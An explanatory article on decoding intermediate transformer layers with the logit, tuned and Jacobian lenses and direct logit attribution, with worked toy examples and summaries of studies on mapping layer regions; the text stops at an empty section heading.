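# Locating functional layer regions in transformer language models with the logit lens and related probes

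## What passes between layers, and what a layer region is

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Nearly all well-known language models are transformers, which process text through a series of similar steps called layers. Researchers can convert the numbers at an intermediate layer into words and see how the words change from one layer to the next. Many of them then divide the layers into regions by function. For example, they might say that early layers parse the input, middle layers process it further, and the last few determine the next word. Judging such a division requires some knowledge of how information moves through a transformer.

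### The running sum

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A model's vocabulary is the full list of tokens it can handle. The model then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is thousands long in a large model. It keeps one vector for every token position, and each layer updates all of them. Northeastern's *Week 1*, a tutorial from a university course on interpretability, shows this as a grid with a column for each token and a row for each layer.

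A layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions. For each position, it computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, then combines information from them in proportion to those weights. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block works on each position separately. It projects the vector into a wider space, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back to the original length. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) credits attention mainly with routing and combining information across positions, and MLP blocks often with transforming features and retrieving facts.

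Neither block replaces the vector. Each adds its output to it. With hₗ for the vector at one position after layer l, and leaving out some rescaling inside the blocks, the update is

h′ₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁)

hₗ = h′ₗ + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

where the attention term also draws on the vectors at earlier positions. Substituting backwards as far as h₀, the vector the token started with, gives

hₗ = h₀ + Σₖ [Attnₖ(hₖ₋₁) + MLPₖ(h′ₖ)], for k from 1 to l.

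This running total is the residual stream. Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) popularised the idea that each block "reads" the stream by taking it as input and "writes" to it by adding its output. In a standard transformer, components in different layers or at different positions can affect one another only through the stream, which *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a proposition. Whatever layer 30 gets from layer 5 must therefore be in one of these vectors in between.

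After the last layer, a final normalisation rescales the vector to a standard size. The model then multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, a fixed table with one vector per vocabulary token, to get a raw score for each token, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. In a three-token vocabulary, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

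Some recent models replace the single sum with hyper-connections, which keep several parallel vectors, or streams, at each position and mix them with learned weights. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who build on this design in *GHC*, argue that a single vector of fixed width, to which every block adds with equal weight, can dilute what later blocks contribute and make early information hard to retrieve. DeepSeek describes a version of hyper-connections in its report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Decoding an intermediate layer of such a model requires choosing which stream, or mixture of streams, to decode. The formulas above hold only for the single-stream design.

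### Decoding an early state

An early state can be decoded because each layer adds to a running sum. In a 40-layer model, the vector after layer 40 is the vector after layer 10 plus everything that layers 11 to 40 add. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the model's output in this form and then set all the later additions to zero. This leaves the layer-10 vector, which has the right length to go through the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix, and so yields a score for every token in the vocabulary. This method is called the logit lens, and it is the simplest of the decoding methods. In the Northeastern tutorial's example, the prompt "Miles Davis plays the" decodes first to "thing", then to "jazz", then twice to "horn" and finally to "trumpet".

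*What do your logits know?* (2026) describes such a readout as the model's prediction assuming nothing more is added to the stream. That assumption is reasonable near the final layers, which often barely change the stream, according to earlier work cited in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022).

Applying the unembedding matrix to vectors from earlier layers is risky, because a vector can have the right number of entries without encoding information in the way the matrix decodes it. Models seem to represent many concepts as directions, which are particular patterns across the thousands of numbers in a vector. The unembedding matrix has one direction per token and scores a vector by how far it points along each. The scores at layer 10 are therefore meaningful only if the layer-10 vector already represents "trumpet" along the matrix's direction for "trumpet". Training doesn't ensure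 this, because it optimizes the final predictions. An early layer can write information in any direction that the next few blocks can use, and one of those blocks can later rewrite it in the form the output needs. Because each block's output is added to a running sum, what it writes keeps its direction until a later block cancels it, but this doesn't determine how later blocks use it.

Belrose and colleagues measured how much the encoding changes across layers in Pythia 12B, an open research model. For each layer, they computed which of the vector's numbers rise and fall together across many tokens, then compared these patterns between layers. Two outlier dimensions that appear at layer 4 dominated the comparison. After the researchers removed them, the similarity between layers fell smoothly as the distance between them grew, which they call representational drift. They also found that the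 pattern at the final layer often differs sharply from those at the layers just before it.

Setting the later additions to zero also skews every early readout if the later layers add much the same vector whatever the input, because the output depends on that constant. The unembedding matrix also cannot register some information at all. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a layer-2 vector that holds low-level facts about token position. The vector is orthogonal to the directions in the matrix, so it decodes to gibberish. An early layer may therefore hold a lot of information even when the logit lens shows none.

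### Normalised depth, entropy, KL divergence and CKA

Models differ in their number of layers, so researchers who compare them often give a layer's position as a percentage of the total, called its normalised depth. Layer 22 of a 43-layer model is at about 51%. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) samples 25 evenly spaced layers of Anthropic's Claude models and renumbers them from 0 to 100, so its "L38" means 38% of the way up, whereas in other papers "L38" means the layer with index 38. The sampled layers are about four percentage points apart, so this method cannot locate anything more precisely than that. Layers at the same percentage in different models may also be at different stages of processing. If every model used its last three layers to choose the output word, those layers would make up a quarter of a 12-layer model and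 under 4% of an 80-layer one.

The entropy of a probability distribution, H = −Σ p log₂ p, measures how spread out it is, in bits. A readout that gives four tokens a probability of 0.25 each has an entropy of 2 bits. One that gives a single token 0.97 and three others 0.01 each has an entropy of about 0.24 bits. A fall in entropy with depth means only that the readouts are concentrating probability on fewer tokens, which may be the wrong ones.

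KL divergence detects that case because it compares a readout with another distribution, usually the model's final output. For a final distribution P and a readout Q, it is Σ P log₂(P/Q), which is zero only when the two are equal. Suppose the final output gives "trumpet" 0.8 and "piano" 0.2, while an early readout gives them 0.5 each. The divergence is about 0.28 bits. Swapping P and Q gives 0.32, so the order matters. Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability over many positions, once for the final output of GPT-Neo-2.7B and once for its logit lens readouts. The two averages were around 4 to 5 bits apart at most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 12B and a Pythia model 75 times smaller were 0.0068 bits apart.

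Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two layers without decoding either into words. It is computed by running the same inputs through both layers, recording how similar every pair of inputs is at each layer, and measuring how well the two tables of similarities agree. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, describes CKA as the cosine of the angle between the two tables after centring, which removes any offset common to all inputs. The score runs from 0 to 1. Suppose one layer gives "cat" and "dog" the vector (1, 0) and "seven" the vector (0, 1). A layer that rotates all three vectors by ninety degrees keeps the grouping and scores 1 against the first. A layer that groups "cat" with "seven" and leaves "dog" apart scores 0.25, with dot products as the similarity measure. Because CKA ignores rotation, which can ruin a direct decoding,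 two layers can score 1 and still give quite different readouts under the logit lens.

### Three claims about a region

A layer region is a run of consecutive layers that share some measured property and that researchers interpret as sharing a role. A boundary is the layer, or stretch of layers, where one region changes to the next. Gurnee and colleagues divide their models into "sensory", "workspace" and "motor" regions, with boundaries at about 38% and 92% of depth. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) summarises a scheme with four phases: detokenization (roughly, joining word fragments into meaningful units), feature engineering, prediction ensembling and residual sharpening (suppressing irrelevant features to finalise the prediction).

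Labels like these tend to conflate three claims: that some statistic changes at a certain depth, that the layers on either side do different jobs, and, the strongest claim, that each side is a self-contained part of the model.

To show that a statistic changes between layers, it is enough to measure it at every layer over many inputs, compare it with a chance baseline, and check that the change holds for other inputs and settings. The result can still mislead. Gurnee and colleagues use CKA to find three blocks of mutually similar layers, but they note that the transitions are more gradual in some models and that sampling only some of the layers exaggerates their sharpness. They also acknowledge that several of their statistics come from a single decoding method, the Jacobian lens. That lens finds almost nothing meaningful in roughly the first third of the layers, possibly because those layers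 hold nothing it could express, or because it fails there.

Establishing what a layer region does requires intervening on the model. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) notes that a high logit lens score shows that a state lines up with an answer, but does not establish that the model uses the information afterwards. Researchers therefore remove (ablate) or replace part of the running model and see which behaviours suffer. Barez and colleagues call a part necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour suffers without it, sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything else is overwritten with reference values, and specific if intervening on the part leaves other behaviours intact. Specificity matters most for telling regions apart, because if deleting early layers and deleting late layers both make the model worse at everything, their jobs could be the same. The evidence that their jobs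 differ is stronger if deleting early layers harms one task and deleting late layers harms another. If an intervention has no effect, the part may still matter, since a redundant pathway may be compensating for it.

*How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 43-layer model with four parallel streams. Two of the streams dominate what blocks read in most of layers 0–21, and the other two dominate in most of layers 22–42. The streams also exchange information mainly in the earlier half. These statistics alone don't show whether the change at mid-depth matters to how the model works, but an intervention showed that it does. Switching off the exchange in the earlier half raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 41%, compared with 1.9% in the later half. Fixing each early exchange step at its average setting raised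 perplexity by only 0.2%, so the early exchange is important but does nearly the same thing for every token. These results don't establish what the early layers as a whole are for.

The largest change in a statistic can also occur outside the layers that encode a new skill. *Mechanistic Interpretability-Guided Selective Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Centimeter-Level Flood Depth Estimation* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned to estimate the depth of floodwater from pictures. Measured by CKA, fine-tuning changed layers 13 to 22 the most, with a low of 0.395 at layer 17. But when researchers used a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal states, they found the water's depth encoded in layers 23 to 38, where CKA stayed between 0.68 and 0.78. The probe shows where the depth estimate is available, but not where the model uses it.

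Self-containment is a stricter requirement. A self-contained region should depend on the rest of the model through a narrow, describable input, keep working when researchers hold the rest at reference values, and confine most of the damage when they break something inside it. The architecture does not enforce this separation. Every block receives the sum of what all earlier blocks have written, so layer 40 can draw directly on layer 2. Any separation between regions must therefore come from training, and researchers have to look for it. Gurnee and colleagues compare the middle layers to the shared store of global workspace theory, a theory about how separate processors in the brain exchange information. They state that they have no evidence of encapsulated modules outside that store.

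The evidence needed for a map of layer regions depends on its use. A reliable change in a statistic is enough for choosing where to read a model's states. For example, if Jacobian lens readouts are most informative between roughly 38% and 92% of depth in Claude Sonnet 4.5, as Barez and colleagues report from the original study, then that is the range to read. Steering (adding a vector to the stream to shift behaviour), pruning (deleting layers to save computation) and fine-tuning only selected layers all change the model, and readouts alone are a poor guide to the effects. Claims about how models think need the most evidence. The claim that a model reasons in its middle layers and only words the result in its last ones requires interventions that separate the reasoning from the wording. Calling the middle layers a distinct reasoner also requires evidence of boundaries between them and the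 other layers.

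## Running the logit lens at every layer

The logit lens requires no training and only one run of the model per prompt. Choosing what to decode and interpreting the result require the most care.

### The procedure

The researcher first chooses prompts and the token positions to read. A transformer computes a prediction at every position, but researchers usually read the last one because it predicts the next word. In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) describe teaching the lens to thirteen philosophy graduate students in a workshop, and conclude that it works best when the prompt has a single predictable token as its continuation. One student wanted to watch a rhyme form in a "roses are red" verse, but the model predicted a more common word that didn't rhyme, so the student had to rewrite the prompt. Long words are also awkward to read with the lens. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct,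 for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, so no single vocabulary entry represents it.

Next, the researcher saves the residual stream at every layer, reading it before attention (hₗ₋₁), between attention and the MLP (h′ₗ), or after the MLP (hₗ). The vector before attention is the previous layer's output, so a paper that reads before each layer gets the same readouts as one that reads after, with the layer numbers shifted by one. The middle reading separates the effect of attention from that of the MLP. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, reads before attention and before the MLP in each layer, and again after the last layer, to find where the correct answer loses to another answer. One reading per layer, after the MLP, is enough for a coarse map of regions.

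Each saved vector then goes through the model's own output step:

qₗ = softmax(W_U · Norm(hₗ))

Here Norm is the final normalisation, W_U is the unembedding matrix, and qₗ is the readout. At the last layer, qₗ should match the model's output exactly, so comparing the two is a way to check the code.

Papers differ in how they treat the normalisation. *Beyond the Training Horizon* uses the model's own output normalisation, while Barez and colleagues leave it out of their formula. The simplest kind divides the whole vector by one number, so omitting it changes the probabilities but not the ranking. Many models also multiply each entry by a learned scale, and omitting that can change the ranking too. Software may save a vector before or after a normalisation, so *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* applies it only to vectors that haven't already been through it.

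The last step is to tabulate, for each layer, the top token, the rank of the eventual answer, the entropy of the readout, and the KL divergence of the final output from the readout. The "eventual answer" can mean the token the model ends up predicting or the correct one, and these differ whenever the model is wrong. Rank can show progress toward the answer before it becomes the top token. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a twelve-layer model reads the sequence A B C A B, and C enters the top 20 at layer 6 but ranks first only at the end.

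Researchers often show the results as a grid of layers and positions, with the top token printed in each cell and the cell coloured by one of the numbers. Each grid covers only one prompt. Another student in the workshop gave the model the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several layers ranked "steward" highly, but the final layer's top token was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The student could not see how to draw a general conclusion about the model from this. Doing so requires averaging over many prompts. *Beyond the Training Horizon*, for instance, reports either the mean probability of the target token or the share of examples in which it ranks first.

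### A worked example

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens and vectors of two numbers. The rows of its unembedding matrix are (0, 1.5) for "the", (1, 1) for "city" and (1.8, 0) for "Paris". The states after three successive layers are (0.2, 1), (1, 1) and (3, 0.5). The model normalises a vector by dividing it by its root mean square, which is the square root of the average of its squared entries.

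For the first state, that divisor is √((0.04 + 1)/2) ≈ 0.721, which gives (0.277, 1.387). The logits are the dot products with the three rows:

- "the": 0 × 0.277 + 1.5 × 1.387 ≈ 2.08
- "city": 1 × 0.277 + 1 × 1.387 ≈ 1.66
- "Paris": 1.8 × 0.277 + 0 × 1.387 ≈ 0.50

Raising e to these powers gives about 8.01, 5.28 and 1.65. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.54, 0.35 and 0.11. The probabilities for the other two states are calculated the same way. The table lists logits and probabilities in the order "the", "city", "Paris". Entropy and KL divergence are calculated with natural logarithms, so they are in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

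| State | Normalised | Logits | Probabilities | Top token | Rank of "Paris" | Entropy | KL from final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 1) | (0.28, 1.39) | 2.08, 1.66, 0.50 | 0.54, 0.35, 0.11 | the | 3 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1.50, 2.00, 1.80 | 0.25, 0.41, 0.34 | city | 2 | 1.08 | 0.23 |
| (3, 0.5) | (1.39, 0.23) | 0.35, 1.63, 2.51 | 0.08, 0.27, 0.65 | Paris | 1 | 0.83 | 0 |

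The KL divergences weight each log ratio by the final probability:

Layer 1: 0.075 ln(0.075/0.536) + 0.270 ln(0.270/0.354) + 0.654 ln(0.654/0.110) ≈ −0.148 − 0.073 + 1.165 ≈ 0.94

Layer 2: 0.075 ln(0.075/0.250) + 0.270 ln(0.270/0.412) + 0.654 ln(0.654/0.338) ≈ −0.090 − 0.114 + 0.433 ≈ 0.23

"Paris" moves up one rank per layer and the KL divergence keeps falling, but the entropy rises before it falls because the second readout is close to an even split. The second layer removes three quarters of the divergence from the final answer, yet entropy alone would make it look like a step backwards. Without normalisation, "Paris" would end with a probability of 0.86 instead of 0.65 because the last vector is long. If a model's vectors grow longer with depth, that alone will make unnormalised readouts look more confident in later layers.

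### GPT-2 in 2020

The blogger nostalgebraist named and described the logit lens in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*. A commenter later pointed out that a paper on BERT, a model trained to fill in masked words, had introduced essentially the same technique a few months earlier. The post's main example ran the largest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on part of the abstract of the paper that introduced GPT-3. This version has 48 layers, vectors of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

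GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to turn vectors back into token scores, so decoding the vector before the first layer roughly recovers the input token. After one layer, the input had nearly vanished from the readout, which was already closer to the final output than to the input in KL divergence. The readout then changed smoothly over the remaining layers. This surprised nostalgebraist, who had expected early layers to resemble the input, late layers to resemble the output, and a gradual switch in between. One commenter found the jump natural because the starting vector can support only a guess based on a single token, while the first layer adds context from all the earlier tokens.

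In an addendum to the post, nostalgebraist repeated the measurement from the input's side, because KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions being compared. The jump was still there but far smaller. The input token often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands, which is low but much better than chance in a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its rank depended on context, and the ranks of three commas in the same passage changed quite differently across layers.

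The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense such as "Garland". Later layers generally gave words of the right part of speech or register, and then better guesses, though some tokens skipped a phase. By the middle layers, the model's final top token was usually near the top, and the remaining layers refined the ranking. After "an aut", GPT-2's guess changed from "oreceptor" to "oregressive". The readout can also settle on a wrong answer. After "model with 175", the guess changed from "million" to a comma, but the true next word was "billion".

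This sequence informally divides the layers into regions, but the only sharp boundary comes after the first layer, and its size depends on how it is measured. In the post, nostalgebraist attributed the otherwise gradual change to two features of GPT-2. Each layer adds to its input, which makes it easy to leave the encoding unchanged, and training penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. Neither feature guarantees a readable residual stream. Nostalgebraist noted that a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute the same outputs.

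### Models that behave differently

In May 2021, nostalgebraist added a notebook that tried the lens on models with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters, including CTRL and the open GPT-Neo family. It also looked separately at the attention and MLP blocks, and tested a modified decoder that helped greatly with some models. According to Belrose and colleagues, the original lens failed to extract useful information from GPT-Neo, and the modification was to keep the model's last layer in the decoder:

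q = softmax(W_U · Norm(h + F_L(h)))

where F_L(h) is what the last layer would add if it received h directly. The repair was only partly successful. In Belrose and colleagues' example from GPT-Neo-2.7B, the readouts made no sense before layer 21.

They also found that in BLOOM and OPT 125M, two other open models, the top token was often the input token itself in more than half of the layers. In GPT-2's readouts, the input token disappeared early. A layer map that assumed this early disappearance in all transformers would be wrong for BLOOM and OPT 125M.

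### Decodable and used information

A decodable token may go unused because it is left over from earlier processing. Barez and colleagues point out that a vector can still carry information that no later layer uses. Later layers can also overwrite a token that was the top prediction at layer 10.

Activation patching can test whether a state affects the output by copying a vector from one run of the model into another. Lincroft and colleagues give an example with two prompts, one about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Colosseum. At layer 20, the vector at the word "Tower" decodes to "France" first and "Paris" third. When they copied it into the Colosseum prompt at the same layer, the model's answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris", even though "Paris" was not the vector's top decoded token.

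A model can also use information that no readout shows. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), which decodes what models compute while producing filler tokens, notes that the lens misses computation carried by attention patterns and directions that the unembedding matrix doesn't read out. Switching to a Jacobian lens gave the same readout, so the choice of lens didn't explain the missing information.

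One of nostalgebraist's examples shows how hard it can be to tell whether a position already holds information that the lens can't read or only receives it in later layers. The prompt was a sentence about people who say "plasma" and mean a state of matter, followed by "Other times, when people say plasma". GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but at the position where it made the prediction, the word ranked poorly until the last few layers. This is consistent with the word being present there earlier in a form the lens couldn't read. It is also consistent with attention copying the word late from the position of the first "plasma", where the lens ranked it unusually high through the layers.

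Information may also appear late in the logit lens only because its format changes. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) tested this on analogy questions in Google's Gemma-2-9B by comparing the logit lens with a linear classifier trained at each layer to pick the right option. The classifier's probability for the correct answer typically rose at an earlier layer than the logit lens's did. This suggests that some information is present before the logit lens shows it, but the classifier has an advantage because it was trained on labelled answers and may compute part of the answer itself. A standard control is to train a second classifier on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy from the first's. If the two score about the same, the first classifier's accuracy is weak evidence of what the vector encodes.

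A further problem with treating the readouts as successive beliefs is that some of the apparent revision comes from the decoder. The 2020 post described the readouts as what GPT "believes" after each step. Belrose and colleagues object that the lens's consistent skew makes part of the change between layers predictable, which a rational agent's changes of belief should not be.

Many researchers respond by applying the logit lens only to the later layers. *Reading Between the Dots* uses the second half of the network and pools across positions. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), which studies how models choose between writing systems, uses the last ten layers, where romanised word fragments are legible, and treats its results as evidence of decodability only. These precautions are sensible, but studies that leave out the early layers cannot locate a boundary there.

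### Direct logit attribution

The logit lens decodes the running total, so a sudden change in the readout at one layer can result from support that built up earlier. This complicates the suggestion in *Agentic Large Language Models* that if "Paris" jumps from 100th to first place at layer 14, then the attention heads (the parallel units within an attention block) or the MLP in that layer are responsible for retrieving the fact. Direct logit attribution decodes only what one layer, block or head adds. Leaving normalisation aside, the contribution of a component's output Δ to the score of token y is the dot product r_y · Δ, where r_y is the token's row in the unembedding matrix. The final vector is a sum, so the final logit is the sum of these contributions.

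In the toy model, the second layer adds (1, 1) − (0.2, 1) = (0.8, 0), and the third adds (2, −0.5). Dividing every part by the root mean square of the final vector, about 2.15, accounts for the normalisation:

| Part of the final vector | "the" | "city" | "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First state, (0.2, 1) | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| Added by layer 2, (0.8, 0) | 0 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| Added by layer 3, (2, −0.5) | −0.35 | 0.70 | 1.67 |
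| Final logit | 0.35 | 1.63 | 2.51 |

The logit lens gives "city" after layer 2, although layer 2's own contribution favours "Paris". Layer 3 makes the largest contribution to "Paris" and also lowers the score for "the", which the lens would show only as a change in the totals. The contributions must share a divisor to add up to the correct total. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives a formula that normalises each layer's output separately, which in this example would make the contributions to "Paris" add up to about 5.5 instead of 2.51.

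Researchers can split the contributions further. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) divides each attention head's contribution by the position the information came from, to show how much each span of the prompt contributes to a token's score. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) applies the method to heads in a model that fills a grid with digits. One head lowered a digit's score in every cell of a column that already contained it, and slightly raised it in neighbouring columns. When the column lacked the digit, the head raised the digit's score throughout that column. A logit lens reading at that layer would have combined the head's effect with everything written before it.

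The method counts only the direct route from a component to the output. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) describes the errors this causes for early heads. Later attention can amplify or cancel a head's output, and cancellation can reverse the sign of the head's true effect. Later MLPs can turn an output that looks unrelated to the answer into the answer. A trained linear correction could in principle repair the errors from attention, but not those from MLPs, which are nonlinear.

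*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) makes a stronger criticism. If an MLP affects the model's output only through a later attention head, decoding the MLP's output directly skips the head's transformation and shows a side effect that may look meaningful but is an illusion. The correct reading applies the head's matrix before decoding. Even that isn't enough for a component whose role is to determine where later heads attend, since its output may never become part of the answer.

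These errors affect early layers most. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) notes that late layers project more directly onto the output, so direct contributions overstate their importance. A plot of direct contributions by depth will therefore tend to rise in later layers even when the output depends heavily on earlier ones. The results also depend on the unit of counting. Treating each attention head as one component, instead of counting its 64 channels separately, raised attention's apparent share by two thirds.

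## Choosing between the logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses

The logit lens can return noise in early layers because the encoding drifts with depth. The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens both try to fix this by changing the vector before decoding it. One formula covers all three lenses:

qₗ = softmax(W_U · Norm(Aₗhₗ + bₗ))

Each layer has its own square matrix Aₗ and constant vector bₗ. For the logit lens, Aₗ is the identity matrix I, which leaves a vector unchanged, and bₗ is zero. For the tuned lens, Aₗ and bₗ are trained so that the lens's output matches the model's final predictions. For the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, Aₗ is computed from the model's derivatives and bₗ is zero.

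In the toy model with three tokens, the logit lens decodes the first state, (0.2, 1), to "the", but a correction can change the result to "Paris". Suppose the later layers tend to add twice the second number to the first and shrink the second to a fifth of its value. The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (0, 0.2) applies the same change and turns the state into (2.2, 0.2). Normalising and unembedding that vector gives "Paris" a probability of 0.68, "city" 0.25 and "the" 0.07.

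The matrix may have translated information about "Paris" that was already in the first state, or it may have done some of the later layers' computation itself. Most of the argument over the tuned and Jacobian lenses is about this difference. It matters for a layer map because a lens that does the later layers' computation will show a result at an earlier layer than the one where the model computes it.

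### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues derived the tuned lens in 2023 by correcting the logit lens in two steps. They first added a constant vector bₗ to account for the average of what the later layers add. They then introduced a matrix Aₗ that converts the state to the final layer's encoding. Together, the matrix and vector form an affine map, meaning a matrix multiplication plus a constant.

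Training chooses the map that minimises the average KL divergence of the readout from the final output:

minimise E[KL(p ‖ qₗ)] over Aₗ and bₗ

where p is the model's final distribution. The training target is the model's own prediction, right or wrong, and not the true next token. This gives the map no incentive to learn facts that the model lacks. Each map starts as the identity and trains for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens, or some 66 million tokens in all, while the model itself stays fixed.

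The tuned lens was a large improvement on the logit lens. Its perplexity was lower across the models tested, including BLOOM, where the logit lens had struggled. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it had much less systematic bias toward certain tokens. Maps trained on one layer of Pythia 12B usually worked on nearby layers too, and the penalty for moving a map was larger between layers with less similar patterns of covariation (a rank correlation of −0.78 between penalty and similarity). That supports the idea that the maps correct for drift. A map trained on LLaMA 13B also transferred to Vicuna 13B, a version fine-tuned for chat, adding at most 0.3 bits per byte of divergence from the final output.

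However, the skew test compares only averages, so a lens that ignored its input and always gave the average final output would pass it perfectly. Only the perplexity results show that the tuned lens extracts information about the particular text.

Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the lens relies on the same features as the model. They found the directions in the residual stream that most influenced the lens's output, and removing these from the running model tended to have disproportionately large effects on the model's output too. A stricter test was whether manipulating a state changes both outputs in similar ways. They concluded that the lens uses features similar to the model's own, which is evidence that its predictions don't come from irrelevant traces. This doesn't establish that the model has reached the predicted answer by the layer where the lens shows it, because a feature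 can matter to the answer long before the model computes the answer.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens dates from July 2026, when Gurnee and colleagues introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a table of slopes. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes as input j changes. Here the input is the state at layer l and position t, and the output is the final-layer state at the same position or a later one, t′:

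K = ∂h(L, t′) / ∂h(l, t)

Adding a small vector δ to the earlier state changes the final state by about Kδ. The lens matrix is the average of K over source positions, present and later target positions, and about a thousand prompts:

Jₗ = E[∂h(L, t′) / ∂h(l, t)], with t′ ≥ t

The readout is softmax(W_U · Norm(Jₗhₗ)). Its top tokens are those that a state like hₗ tends to make the model produce, now or later, on average across many contexts.

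The logit lens is the special case in which Jₗ = I. At a single position, the final state is the earlier state plus everything that later layers add, so

∂h(L, t) / ∂h(l, t) = I + ∂(later additions) / ∂h(l, t)

Dropping the second term and ignoring later positions leaves I. Later positions have no identity term, because one position can influence another only through attention. Nothing is added after the last layer, so Jₗ is the identity there and the two lenses agree, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes.

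Averaging the Jacobian over many texts is meant to remove effects that depend on how a particular prompt uses a concept. If a state contains "Mars", strengthening it may push the model toward "red" in a question about colours and toward "war" in a passage about mythology. These effects should largely average out over a thousand unrelated texts, leaving the tendency to say "Mars" itself. A Jacobian from a single prompt would mix that tendency with the prompt-specific effects.

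The average Jacobian is still a rough tool, because a derivative describes small changes and the lens applies the matrix to the whole state. One reimplementation, *JLence*, compares its Jacobian with the effect of nudging the state, and the two agree to within about 1–2%. This confirms that the code computes the derivative correctly, but not that the derivative is a good guide to large changes.

Fitting the Jacobian lens takes one backward pass (the computation that yields derivatives) per prompt for each number in the state vector. With 5,120 numbers in the vector, ten prompts take 51,200 passes, though software can batch them. Gurnee and colleagues found that ten prompts of 128 tokens were enough to beat the logit and tuned lenses, and that more prompts brought modest gains. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, an outside review that Anthropic requested, reports fitting a lens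 to Qwen3.5-397B with four prompts in about an hour on eight H200 processors.

Several details of the method are optional. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the default target is the penultimate layer, because including the last layer sometimes adds noise to the readouts. Researchers can also hold attention patterns fixed while computing derivatives, or use medians instead of means. Gurnee and colleagues found broadly consistent results across these choices.

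The Jacobian lens also provides vectors that researchers can use in experiments. Each row of W_U·Jₗ is a J-lens vector, the direction at layer l associated with one token. The J-space is the set of states that are non-negative combinations of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25. To swap "Mars" for "Venus" in a state h, a researcher measures how much of each token's vector h contains, exchanges the two amounts and leaves the rest unchanged. If V holds the two vectors as columns and V⁺ is its pseudoinverse, the amounts are c = V⁺h, and the new state is h + V(c_swapped − c).

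### Comparing the three on known intermediates

To compare the lenses, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts on which the model should compute a known word that appears in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The sets covered multi-hop questions, word associations, multilingual prompts, order of operations in arithmetic, rhyming verse and typing errors. For each prompt, they chose one position in advance and checked whether the known word was among the lens's top k tokens at any layer. They summarised the recovery rate over a range of k as a single score, which would be 1 for a lens that always ranked the word first.

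The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multi-hop questions and associations, but substantial on the other four. The tuned lens came last, and it recovered almost nothing on associations and verse. In those two sets, the readout position came just before an uninformative next token, so a lens that favours the next token was unlikely to show the hidden word.

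They also tested the directions by intervening on them. Removing the J-lens vector for the hidden word from multi-hop prompts changed the model's output about twice as much, in KL divergence, as removing the logit or tuned lens vector. In all three sizes of Claude tested, swapping one hidden word for another along J-lens vectors changed the answer to the one implied by the new word substantially more often than swapping along the other lenses' vectors. The swap is better evidence than the removal, because removing any direction the model uses heavily will disturb its output, whereas a successful swap must produce a specific answer.

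The ranking reversed on the tuned lens's training objective, which is KL divergence from the final output. The tuned lens had the lowest divergence at every depth, and the J-lens had a higher divergence than the logit lens through most of the network. A low divergence is therefore not evidence that a lens shows the steps leading to the final output.

The comparison is of limited use for mapping layers because a hidden word counted as recovered if it appeared at any layer, so the scores don't measure where it appeared. According to the outside review, versions of the J-lens restricted to the present position only mildly outperformed the logit lens, and including later positions accounted for the rest of the gap. Much of the measured gain may therefore come from looking for words the model could say later, not from correcting for drift in the encoding. However, the review also cautions that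 hidden words probably persist into late layers, where the logit lens works well, so a test that accepts any layer would miss an improvement in earlier ones.

The reviewer's team tried to replicate the results on Qwen 3.6 27B, using a J-lens fitted to 25 prompts, and partly succeeded. They reproduced the multilingual and typing-error results and judged the association results a success, but they failed to reproduce the verse and arithmetic results, possibly because of experimenter error or a weaker model. On multi-hop questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the hidden word, perhaps because the questions were too easy and pairs such as "France" and "Paris" are closely related. The reviewer was still persuaded that the J-lens is better than the logit lens.

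### Why the tuned lens skips ahead

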